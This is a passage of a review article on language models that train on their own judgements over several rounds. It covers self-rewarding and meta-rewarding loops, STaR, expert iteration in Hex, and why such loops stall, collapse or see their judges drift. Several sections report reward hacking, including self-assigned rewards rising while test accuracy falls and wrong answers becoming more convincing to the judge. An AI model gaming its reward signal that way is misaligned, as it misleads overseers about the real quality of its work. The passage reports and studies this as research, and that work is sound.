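# Saturation and compounding errors in language models trained on their own judgements over many rounds

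## How a model trains on its own judgements

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of text, then train it further on examples of good answers, or on comparisons between better and worse ones. People have traditionally supplied these examples and comparisons, but expert labour is expensive. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that human feedback may no longer provide much information once a model is about as good as the people grading it.

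A model can train on its own judgements by writing answers, grading them, and training on the ones it grades higher. The resulting model then repeats the process, and each full cycle is called a round. In published runs, models usually improve for a few rounds and then stall, and some get worse. Stalls are hard to explain mainly because the same model writes and judges the answers, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of the two roles.

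Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" for any training loop that runs without continuing human labelling, including loops that use a separate verifier program. A self-judging loop is a narrower case in which the model being trained makes the judgements. Both fit the outline in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where a loop generates several answers, verifies them, and updates the model towards the ones that scored well. *Mind the Gap* says that for a round to help, the answers must differ in quality, the judge's scores must carry some information about which are better (measured as the generation-verification gap), and the updated model must reproduce the quality of the filtered answers.

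### One prompt, one round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues built a simple loop in which a model trains on its own judgements. They started with Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 2 70B, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written prompts and answers plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They kept only the grading examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had. The first judge therefore learned from human judgement, but later rounds added no more of it.

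Suppose the prompt is "How do I keep basil alive indoors?" The model samples four answers, with enough randomness that they differ. The same model then grades each answer out of five, following an instruction that gives one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, good organisation and an assistant's style, and expert quality. It writes a short justification before each score. Because the scores vary between readings, it grades each answer three times and takes the average.

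Say the averages come out at 4.33, 3.67, 3.67 and 2.33. The highest and lowest answers become a preference pair, two answers to one prompt with one marked as better, and the middle two go unused. Had all four averaged 4, the prompt would have produced nothing, since the procedure throws away ties. Over the whole pool of prompts this gave 3,964 pairs in the first self-judged round and 6,942 in the next. Training on the first batch produced a new model, and that model wrote and graded the answers for the second batch. (The prompts themselves came from a separate, fixed model in the main runs.)

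No step in this round checks an answer against anything known about basil.

### Who judges

Some loops use an outside grader, a source of judgement that training does not change, such as an answer key, a program that runs tests, or human labels. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", has the model write out worked solutions and keeps those whose final answer matches the key. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) applied an older, related method, expert iteration, to the board game Hex. A slow search through possible moves serves as the expert, and a fast network learns to imitate it. The search gets stronger along with the network, but the rules of Hex still determine who wins.

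Outside graders make mistakes too. STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so it accepts a bad argument that happens to reach the right number. But its standard cannot loosen from one round to the next. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about compilers and proof checkers, whose reliability does not depend on how good the model has become.

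Without an answer key, a training loop can use the model's majority answer as the label. In the usual method, described in *TTVS* (2026), the model generates N solutions to a question, the most common final answer becomes the label, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model attempts 17 × 24 eight times, and five attempts end in 408, two in 398 and one in 418. The five correct attempts earn the reward, but if five had ended in 398, those five would have earned it instead. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a majority-vote label can be wrong: the answer the model gives most often may itself be wrong, or a small sample may miss the model's most common answer. Drawing more samples fixes only the second problem. Voting also requires final answers that a program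 can compare, so it can't be used for the basil question.

A written critique and score, as in the self-rewarding loop, works on nearly any prompt. It comes in several forms. Song and colleagues tested judges that give the probability of the word "Correct", judges that reason first and then score from 1 to 10, and knockout tournaments in which the judge compares answers two at a time. The bigger choice is which copy of the model does the judging. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) distinguishes a fixed judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, from a moving judge, which is the current model. Stranges and Yang suspected that a moving judge would make training less stable because the target shifts as the model learns. In their runs, the training loss fell by 0.0059 with the fixed judge and by 0.0033 with the moving judge, but this is weak evidence about which judge led to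 better answers, because the loss measures how well the model fits the judge's preferences.

The possible causes of a stall depend on where the judgements come from. When a loop with an answer key stops improving, the cause can't be a deteriorating judge, but it may be a shortage of problems that the model can solve only some of the time. A loop that uses majority votes stops learning from a question once all the samples for it agree, because they all earn the same reward. A stall is much harder to explain when the model writes its own judgements. The generator may have run out of better answers, the judge may no longer be able to rank the answers it sees, or the judge's standards may have changed, and all three look alike on a chart of benchmark scores.

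### From judgements to a new model

The simplest way to use the judgements is to fine-tune the model on the answers that passed, adjusting its parameters to make those texts more probable. STaR does this, starting each round from the original pretrained model and training it on the newest data. The self-rewarding loop instead continues from the previous round's model. This affects how errors compound, because in STaR a learned error reaches the next round only if it appears again in the new training data, while the self-rewarding loop also carries forward the parameter changes from earlier rounds.

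Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own highly rated answers did not improve it. They added to the training data 11,254 answers that the model had given a perfect score of 5, and the resulting model won 29% of comparisons against the baseline and lost 30%. Training on preference pairs, which match a better answer with a worse one, did improve the model. One possible explanation is that the model could already write the highly rated answers, and the new information came from the contrast with the bad ones.

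To train on pairs they used Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for human preferences. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood when training began. An answer's gain $g(y)$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become since training began:

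$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity to minimise is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over all pairs and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. At the start both gains are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred answer then becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one ten times less so, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ (the value in the self-rewarding runs) drops to about 0.49. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the largest push. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference.

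The DPO formula uses only which answer won, not the size of the gap between the scores. A pair scored 4.33 against 2.33 counts the same as one scored 4.33 against 4. A pair that the judge got backwards counts as much as one it got right, but pushes the model in the opposite direction. A loop can also slow down when its judge gives many answers the same score, because a tie gives DPO no winner to train on. When Stranges and Yang had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate answers from 1 to 10, 42.78% of pairs got equal ratings. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the scores bunched at 4, and their two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs.

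The third option is reinforcement learning, with the judgement itself as the reward. The model samples answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same objective, so the two methods have the same optimum if preferences follow the statistical model they assume. The divergence penalty is partly meant to keep the model among answers that the reward was accurate on, but this protection can weaken over repeated rounds. In Song and colleagues' reinforcement-learning version of a round, the reference is the current model, so the penalty limits how far the model can move in one round but not over many.

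Reinforcement learning also changes what counts as a round. A DPO round may cover thousands of pairs. In the majority-vote runs that He and colleagues analyse, the model samples, votes and makes one small update before voting again, so a thousand steps contain a thousand fresh judgements. Three rounds of DPO therefore can't be compared directly with a thousand steps of reinforcement learning.

### One try or many

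For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measures are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate them by drawing $n$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample draws that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The distance between the two can be very large: their code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

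Pass@1 and pass@10 can easily move in opposite directions when a model trains on its own votes. Suppose a test has two problems. At first the model is right 60% of the time on one and 20% of the time on the other, where its most common answer is wrong. Its pass@1 is 0.40 and its pass@10 is about 0.95. If the model is then trained on its most common answer to each problem until it always gives that answer, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first problem and falls to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 0.50, so a study that reports only pass@1 would record a gain. But pass@10 falls to 0.50, because the model no longer ever gives the right answer to the second problem.

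### Telling a stall from a collapse from a drifting judge

Saturation means that further rounds bring little or no gain. To establish it, a researcher has to test the model after successive rounds on questions outside the training data, with answers graded by something other than the loop's own judge. The scores must differ no more between rounds than they do between repeated runs. If the model already scores near the maximum on the test, its scores will plateau whether or not it is still improving.

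Collapse means that measured quality falls well below its peak. Detecting it requires the same outside scores and a longer run, since the latest round is compared with the best earlier one. Collapse can't be detected from the loop's own reward. For majority-vote training, He et al. plot the reward that the model assigns itself, how often that reward agrees with the true answer, and accuracy on separate test problems. The model's reward kept rising while agreement and test accuracy began to fall. This pattern is reward hacking, in which optimisation raises the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure.

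Judge drift is a change over rounds in what the judge rewards that makes its scores agree less with correctness or with human preference. Measuring it requires an experiment in which the answers stay fixed and only the judge changes. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, stored every request sent to the judge during a run and later sent the identical requests to another model. Comparing two separately trained runs would not have isolated the difference between the judges, because each judge would also have shaped the generator whose answers it scored. Sending the same stored requests to the judge from each round would measure drift directly if the correct verdicts were known.

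*RecurSE* (2026) followed a 9-billion-parameter model during its training as a judge. Until about step 130, its accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts and the calibration of its checking improved together. After that, the verdicts kept getting more accurate while the checking got worse, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the drift.

Keeping the judge fixed while the answers change isolates the generator's contribution to false acceptances. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) applied the starting model's judge to wrong answers from before and after self-judged training. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Since the judge was fixed, the increase came from wrong answers that had become more persuasive to it. A rising rate of false acceptances is therefore not, on its own, evidence of judge drift.

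### The hope and the worry

Grading an answer is itself an instruction-following task, so training that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it a better judge. The next round's training pairs are then cleaner, and training on them improves the model again. Yuan and colleagues call this "a kind of virtuous circle". Their judge's agreement with human rankings did rise over the rounds they ran, but they wrote that the effect probably saturates in realistic settings. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge updated alongside the model it grades made a small but real improvement on a fixed test of judging, from 92.61 to 93.95, with most of the gain on the hard comparisons. But a fixed test does not contain the errors that the generator in the loop has learned to make, so it can miss the failures that would matter most there.

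The same process can reinforce the judge's mistakes. If the judge prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the pair goes into the training set with its labels reversed, and DPO makes the fluent error more probable. The next model produces the error more often, and it is also the next judge, now trained on that error as an example of a good answer. More data will not correct the mistake if it is systematic. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* derives an error bound in which the term for wrong labels need not shrink as the number of training pairs grows.

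Zhou measured part of this chain on grade-school mathematics. Self-judged training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct, according to an answer key hidden from the loop, went from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded matches with the key, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, which indicates that the judge's reward caused the inflation. This was a harsh setting because the answer format prevented the model from reasoning step by step. With reasoning allowed, the gap between acceptance and correctness was only about 0.09 to 0.13.

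This supports the claim that a generator learns whatever errors its judge misses. The further claim that the next judge then misses more errors needs separate evidence, because the judge never changes in the frozen-judge test.

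## What the first self-judging experiments found in three or four rounds

Yuan and colleagues tested the model as both generator and judge after every round, so their experiment gives some idea of whether the two abilities improve together. The model judged itself in only two rounds, because the first of the three iterations they describe is the seed model, which was trained only on human-derived data.

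### Two rounds with Llama 2 70B

The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 everyday requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The seed model won 9.94% of these comparisons, the first-round model 15.38%, and the second-round model 20.44%. GPT-4 also compared the models with each other on 256 other prompts. It read each pair of answers in both orders, and a split verdict counted as a tie. The first-round model beat the seed model on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The second-round model beat the first-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The second round helped almost as much as the first, with no sign yet of a stall.

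The gains did not extend to requests involving mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Over the two rounds, scores fell on seven of nine older benchmarks with fixed answers, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where accuracy went from 60.27% to 57.70%. They attribute the declines to training prompts that had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test.

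To test the judge, they had it grade human-written answers that people had already ranked.

| Agreement with human rankings | No grading examples | Seed model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking identical | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
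| Spearman rank correlation (1 is perfect) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

Most of the improvement in pairwise agreement with people, 13.6 points, came from the grading examples, which derive from human rankings. The two self-judged rounds added 3 points. Because those rounds contained no new grading examples, the gain is evidence for the virtuous circle, but it is small and has no error margins. In the last round, the share of identical rankings didn't change, and the share of top-scored answers that people also ranked first fell. The wording of the grading prompt had a much larger effect. With a different prompt, the model that had no grading examples agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs instead of 65.1%.

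### Longer answers

The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Language model judges tend to give long answers higher scores, and some also give higher scores to text that resembles their own, so the judge used in training and GPT-4 may have shared a bias. If so, the win rate would rise even if the answers only got longer.

To check for this problem, Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They also found that later models had a larger advantage over a baseline model. This makes it less likely that a quirk of GPT-4 explains the improvement, but longer answers could still explain it, because people can also mistake a longer answer for a better one.

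The loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop each training run by comparing answers from successive checkpoints. Claude 2 labelled no training pairs, but it could have prevented some overtraining that would have occurred in a fully closed loop. All these results come from one base model in one setting, and Yuan and colleagues called them preliminary.

A replication on smaller models suggests that length matters a great deal. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three self-judged rounds on two versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They reported AlpacaEval's ordinary win rate alongside its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage that longer answers enjoy. These are the results for the stronger version, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

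| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate suggests that the loop is still improving slowly. After the length adjustment, the model peaks in the first round and then loses most of what it gained. The weaker version followed the same course, going from 10.65% to 12.58% and back to 10.74%. Declines of two or three points are too small to count as collapse, but they show that a loop can stall after one round while its ordinary win rate keeps rising. Yuan and colleagues published only ordinary win rates, so it is unknown how much of the Llama 2 70B gain would remain after the same adjustment.

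### Training the judge as well

The self-rewarding loop trains the model to answer but never directly trains it to judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that this is a major reason such loops stall, because the judge falls behind and the generator either stops improving or learns to exploit it. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

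The experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the grading examples from the earlier work. In each round the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, graded every answer eleven times, and averaged the scores. It then built two kinds of preference pair.

When forming pairs of answers, the procedure counteracts the judge's bias toward longer answers. It picks the shortest answer with a score near the top as the winner and the longest answer with a score near the bottom as the loser. A parameter $\rho$ sets how close to the top or bottom a score must be. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, any answer at 4.2 or above can be the winner and any answer at 3.8 or below can be the loser. Setting $\rho$ to 0 turns the correction off.

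To build pairs of judgements, the procedure picks the answer whose eleven scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares that answer's judgements two at a time, in both orders, and its verdicts give each one an Elo rating. A judgement with rating $\varepsilon_m$ should beat one with rating $\varepsilon_n$ with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements become the pair. DPO then trains the model on both kinds of pair together.

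The judgement pairs appeared only in the first two rounds. Rounds three and four trained on answers alone.

Wu and colleagues compared this with a self-rewarding loop that had length control but no meta-judge. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
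| Meta-rewarding | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters in both runs, so growing length can't explain these gains. The gains also lasted longer than those in the Mistral replication, whose self-rewarding runs had no length control.

The meta-rewarding judge's agreement with people's rankings of human-written answers peaked after the second round, when judge training ended, and finished slightly below where it started. Agreement was 63.20% before the first round, then 57.73%, 66.64%, 63.35% and 62.96% after the four rounds. Wu and colleagues think the later decline reflects a growing difference between the model's answers and the human ones in the test.

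Their other tests used answers from the original Llama 3 model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, the judge's agreement stayed between 55% and 59% in all four rounds. Guessing would give 50%, and a sample of that size has a standard error of almost 4 points, so this test can hardly detect a trend. In another test, each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers, and the researchers checked whether GPT-4 agreed. Agreement fell from 61.66% to 60.06% in the first round, then rose in each of the next three, reaching 64.50%. This test is closest to how the loop uses its judge, but each judge picked its own pairs, so it could score higher by choosing pairs with an obvious difference in quality.

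The meta-judge quickly came to favour high scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also became more likely to choose a judgement because of its position in the prompt, and Wu and colleagues say this hindered further improvement in the third round. Bias did grow from round to round in this loop, though in the model's judgements of judgements rather than in its answers. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) still lists biases that models share as an open problem for this kind of judge.

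Judge training can continue for more than two rounds in other settings. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), an 11-billion-parameter model learned to judge answers about images over four rounds. Its scores on two benchmarks improved by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one. The share of its generated data that was good enough to train on rose from 19% to 43%. The gains shrank but did not stop, though the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a generator is being trained to score well with the same judge.

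### Whether an untrained judge causes the stall

In the fourth round, self-rewarding gained only 0.62 points and meta-rewarding gained 3.99. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to judge training, but the timing fits this explanation poorly. The two methods were just 0.58 points apart after three rounds, and most of the final gap opened two rounds after judge training had stopped. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, self-rewarding was slightly ahead after round three (28.2% against 27.6%) and behind after round four (27.3% against 29.1%). The 95% confidence intervals for the final scores overlap, since they extend about 2 points either way.

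The two methods also used different length-control settings. Self-rewarding used a $\rho$ of 0 for three rounds and 0.1 in the last, while meta-rewarding used 0, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4. When Wu and colleagues raised the self-rewarding value to 0.3 in the fourth round, its length-controlled win rate rose only to 35.83%, so the last round's setting probably doesn't explain the difference in results. They didn't test self-rewarding with stronger length control in rounds two and three.

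Their own judge measurements allow a more direct test. The model from the previous round labels each round's data, so if poor judging causes a stall, rounds with worse judges should bring smaller gains. The table lists each judge's agreement with GPT-4, measured on the pairs that judge chose, alongside the gain that followed.

| Run and round | Labelling judge's agreement with GPT-4 | Labelling judge's agreement with people | Gain in length-controlled win rate (points) |
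|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 55.17% | 63.04% | 3.45 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 54.89% | 64.14% | 4.49 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 61.13% | 60.23% | 0.62 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 60.06% | 57.73% | 4.81 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 61.57% | 66.64% | 2.79 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 63.43% | 63.35% | 3.99 |

When judges are rated by their agreement with GPT-4, the self-rewarding loop made its largest gain with its worst judge and stalled with a better one, contrary to the expected pattern. The judge's agreement with people fell just before the self-rewarding stall, which does fit the pattern, but in the meta-rewarding run the largest gain came after the lowest agreement with people. The judge also got better at choosing pairs without special training. By the end of round four, the untrained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 64.44% of its chosen pairs, compared with 64.50%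 for the trained one.

The hypothesis could still be true. These tests use human answers or answers from the original model, and a judge may do worse on the answers it scores in round four. Wu and colleagues also mention the simpler problem that answers were approaching the maximum score of 5. A five-point scale can leave no room to score better answers higher, even if the judge's ability to assess quality hasn't changed.

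In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote and solved integration problems, and a frozen copy of the starting model graded the solutions. The model improved by 8% and then levelled off. Here also, the paper gives the frozen judge as the likely cause, but the experiment did not include a loop with an updated judge for comparison. The same plateau would appear if the model produced too few better solutions.

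Zhou and colleagues have stronger evidence that the judge can be at fault, because they kept the same Mistral-7B generator and tried different judges. With written grades, the length-controlled win rate was almost the same after three rounds as at the start. With a separate reward model trained on outside preference data, it rose in every round, from 10.18% to 15.91%. The generator could therefore still produce better answers when the self-judging loop stalled.

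Another experiment scored each answer by its gain $g(y)$ in the DPO formula, which is the rise in the answer's probability. With this score, the same model improved from 10.66% to 14.15%. The model already had some of the information it needed to improve further, but the written grades had failed to bring it out.

This suggests that the judge was weak from the start rather than that it deteriorated. On RewardBench, which tests whether judges prefer the better of two answers, Mistral-7B's written grades were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The Instruct version's were right about 60% of the time. Mistral-7B's written grades also disagreed with its DPO scores on roughly half of all pairs, even pairs the model had just trained on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement could arise because the judge has improved and now rejects its old verdicts. With accuracy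 near 50%, noise seems the more likely explanation.

Their remedy trains the two internal judges to agree and uses only the pairs they agree on. It raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.81% to 24.92% in three rounds. Agreement between the judges can't account for the whole gain, because the method also uses several grading prompts and penalises length. When they removed consistency training from the third round only, the win rate still rose from 18.49% to 22.69%. CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding are other attempts to improve the training signal.

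### Starting without human-derived judgements

The early loops all began with some help from people. Yuan and colleagues found that a loop without the grading examples still improved, but fell further behind the main run in the later round. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed both the human-written answers and the grading examples, then reran self-rewarding and meta-rewarding on Qwen3-8B, a newer and much stronger model. Its length-controlled win rate was 52.37% at the start, 51.29% after self-rewarding and 54.73% after meta-rewarding.

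This fits the idea that the seed data accounted for much of the improvement, though a stronger starting model also has less room to improve. The meta-rewarding result is at least in the direction Wu and colleagues would predict.

Ou and colleagues reached 59.90% with their own method, in a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning. The judge compares answers two at a time, and an answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. The judge also earns a reward when its verdict on a pair matches the ranking that all its verdicts produce together. This rewards consistency but doesn't ensure accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the more formal answer would be perfectly consistent. To limit length bias, the most obvious bias of this kind, the method ignores comparisons between answers whose lengths differ by more than about 20%. The method changes the form of judging, the training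 algorithm and the judge's reward all at once, so we can't tell from its success which of them had limited the older loops.

### Judging mathematics one step at a time

The original loop's clearest weakness was mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, thought this was because the judge had to give a long solution a single score. In their test, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an agreement with people of 0.32 when scoring whole solutions and 0.88 when comparing two candidates for the next step.

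In their loop, the model writes six versions of the next step and compares them in pairs. It continues from the best version, and the best and worst become a preference pair. If all six tie, the procedure goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on individual steps.

OpenAI's o1 wrote roughly 4,200 comparisons of steps, with explanations, for the initial judge. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that agreed with a separate reward model, which was trained on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. The table compares average accuracy on six benchmarks with that of the older whole-answer method, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

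| | Base model | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 36.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, steps | 36.1% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole answers | 48.6% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, steps | 48.6% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Seed training again raised scores more than the self-judged rounds did. In those rounds, step-by-step judging raised the smaller model's score by 4.4 points and the larger model's by 4.7, while whole-answer judging raised the smaller model's by 1.2 and lowered the larger model's by 1.3.

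The drop in the larger model's average score between rounds two and three of whole-answer judging is weak evidence that a collapse was starting, because it comes entirely from two small benchmarks. All six benchmarks count equally in the average, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 only 40. The model lost two problems on the first and four on the second. Most of the larger model's gain from step-by-step judging also comes from these two benchmarks. The smaller model's improvement on the much larger MATH benchmark, from 69.5% to 73.3%, is better evidence that step-by-step judging works.

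Zhang and colleagues also tested the judge on 500 held-out comparisons. Seed training raised the smaller model's score from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three self-judged rounds it was 92.2%. The larger model began and ended those rounds at 95.6%. Changes during the self-judged rounds never exceeded 1.2 points, or six comparisons, so it is safer to say that judging ability stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the changes as a dip followed by a recovery, with judging improving as mathematical ability improves.

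In this experiment, the generator improved over three rounds while the judge's accuracy stayed the same, so a judge that starts out accurate doesn't have to keep improving for a short loop to make progress. Zhang and colleagues stopped after three rounds because of limited resources, and the generator might have stopped improving in later rounds.

On MATH, the average number of steps in the larger model's solutions fell from 8.41 to 5.54, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length. Multiplying the two suggests that whole solutions barely changed in length. Zhang and colleagues consider the longer steps better, and also connect them with the model's preferences as a judge. Since this judge compares steps and never whole solutions, a preference for length would lengthen the steps, just as the earlier judges' preference lengthened the answers.

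## Loops with a correct outside grader

Most loops graded by the rules of a game, an answer key or a set of program tests stall, as self-judging loops do, and some get worse. They are a useful comparison with self-judging loops because a bad judge can't be the cause of their stalls.

### Search as the teacher in Hex

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. In each round of expert iteration, the network first plays against itself to produce a set of positions. A tree search, guided by the network, then runs 10,000 simulations from each position to find a good move. A new network learns to imitate the search's choices and guides the search in the next round.

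The search finds better moves than the network because it tries them out. For each move $a$ in a position $s$, it records how many simulations have tried the move, $n(s,a)$, and their total reward, $r(s,a)$. It next explores the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

where $n(s)$ counts the visits to the position and $c$ and $w$ are constants. The first term is the move's average result so far, the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the third favours moves to which the network gives a high probability $\hat\pi$. With $w = 100$, the value in these experiments, a move with a network probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, but after 999 tries the bonus is only 0.05. A move that the network rates highly but that keeps losing therefore drops down the ranking.

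When Anthony and his co-authors added a trained network to the search, it won 97% of games against the same search without one. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The network's large advantage matters because each round can improve the network only as far as the search outplays it.

A game's rules keep supplying new information because they determine the winner of any finished game, including games unlike any the network has played before. As the network improves, it reaches positions that weaker players never reached, and the search can test moves there too. Its opponent in self-play improves at the same rate, so there are still both wins and losses to learn from. The new information should run out only as play gets close to perfect. The strongest version of the Hex player relied partly on a learned estimate of who was winning, but that estimate came from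 training on the results of finished games.

The network improved in every round, with little variation between five training runs. The final player won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both searched for 10,000 iterations per move, and its training curves had not levelled off. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the method, with about 100,000 times more computation, to reach the top level in Go. It replaced its expert only when a new one beat it, so a bad round could not lower the standard for the next. Anthony and his co-authors found that their loop did not need this check.

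### STaR and the problems it never solved

A language model learning from a fixed list of questions has no equivalent of new board positions, so it can run out of useful problems. This happened in STaR, a loop in which a model trains on its own worked solutions when their final answers match a key. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and for most tasks showed it about ten worked examples. In each round the model made one attempt at every problem it was given.

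When the model got a problem wrong, it tried again with the correct answer as a hint, a step Zelikman and colleagues call rationalisation. One of their questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with five options including "fruit basket" and "grocery cart". If the model chose the fruit basket, its next prompt would mark the grocery cart as correct and ask for an explanation. If the explanation ended with that answer, the procedure added it to the training data without the hint, as though the model had found the answer unaided. The procedure then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything it had kept from that round. Restarting from the original model was meant to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

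On the addition of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds. Without hints it learned in stages, generally doing badly on sums of one length until it had mastered the length below. These are the results on two harder tasks, CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K:

| | Worked examples in the prompt, no training | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
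|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 36.6% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of its training questions used | about 0% | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 3.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Share of its training problems used | about 0% | 25.0% | 28.7% |

The GSM8K run without hints took 36 rounds, and the run with hints took another 10. By the end, the model still had no correct solution to about three quarters of the training problems, so those problems contributed nothing to training. According to Zelikman and colleagues, the loop stops improving when the model stops solving new problems, because it gets no training signal from failures. Hints were meant to fix this, but on GSM8K they supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the problems. The run with hints scored 0.6 points higher, a gain of about eight test problems that the extra rounds could account for.

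Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until performance levelled off and reported the best results. Their scores therefore show that performance stopped improving but give little evidence about whether more rounds would have made the model worse.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

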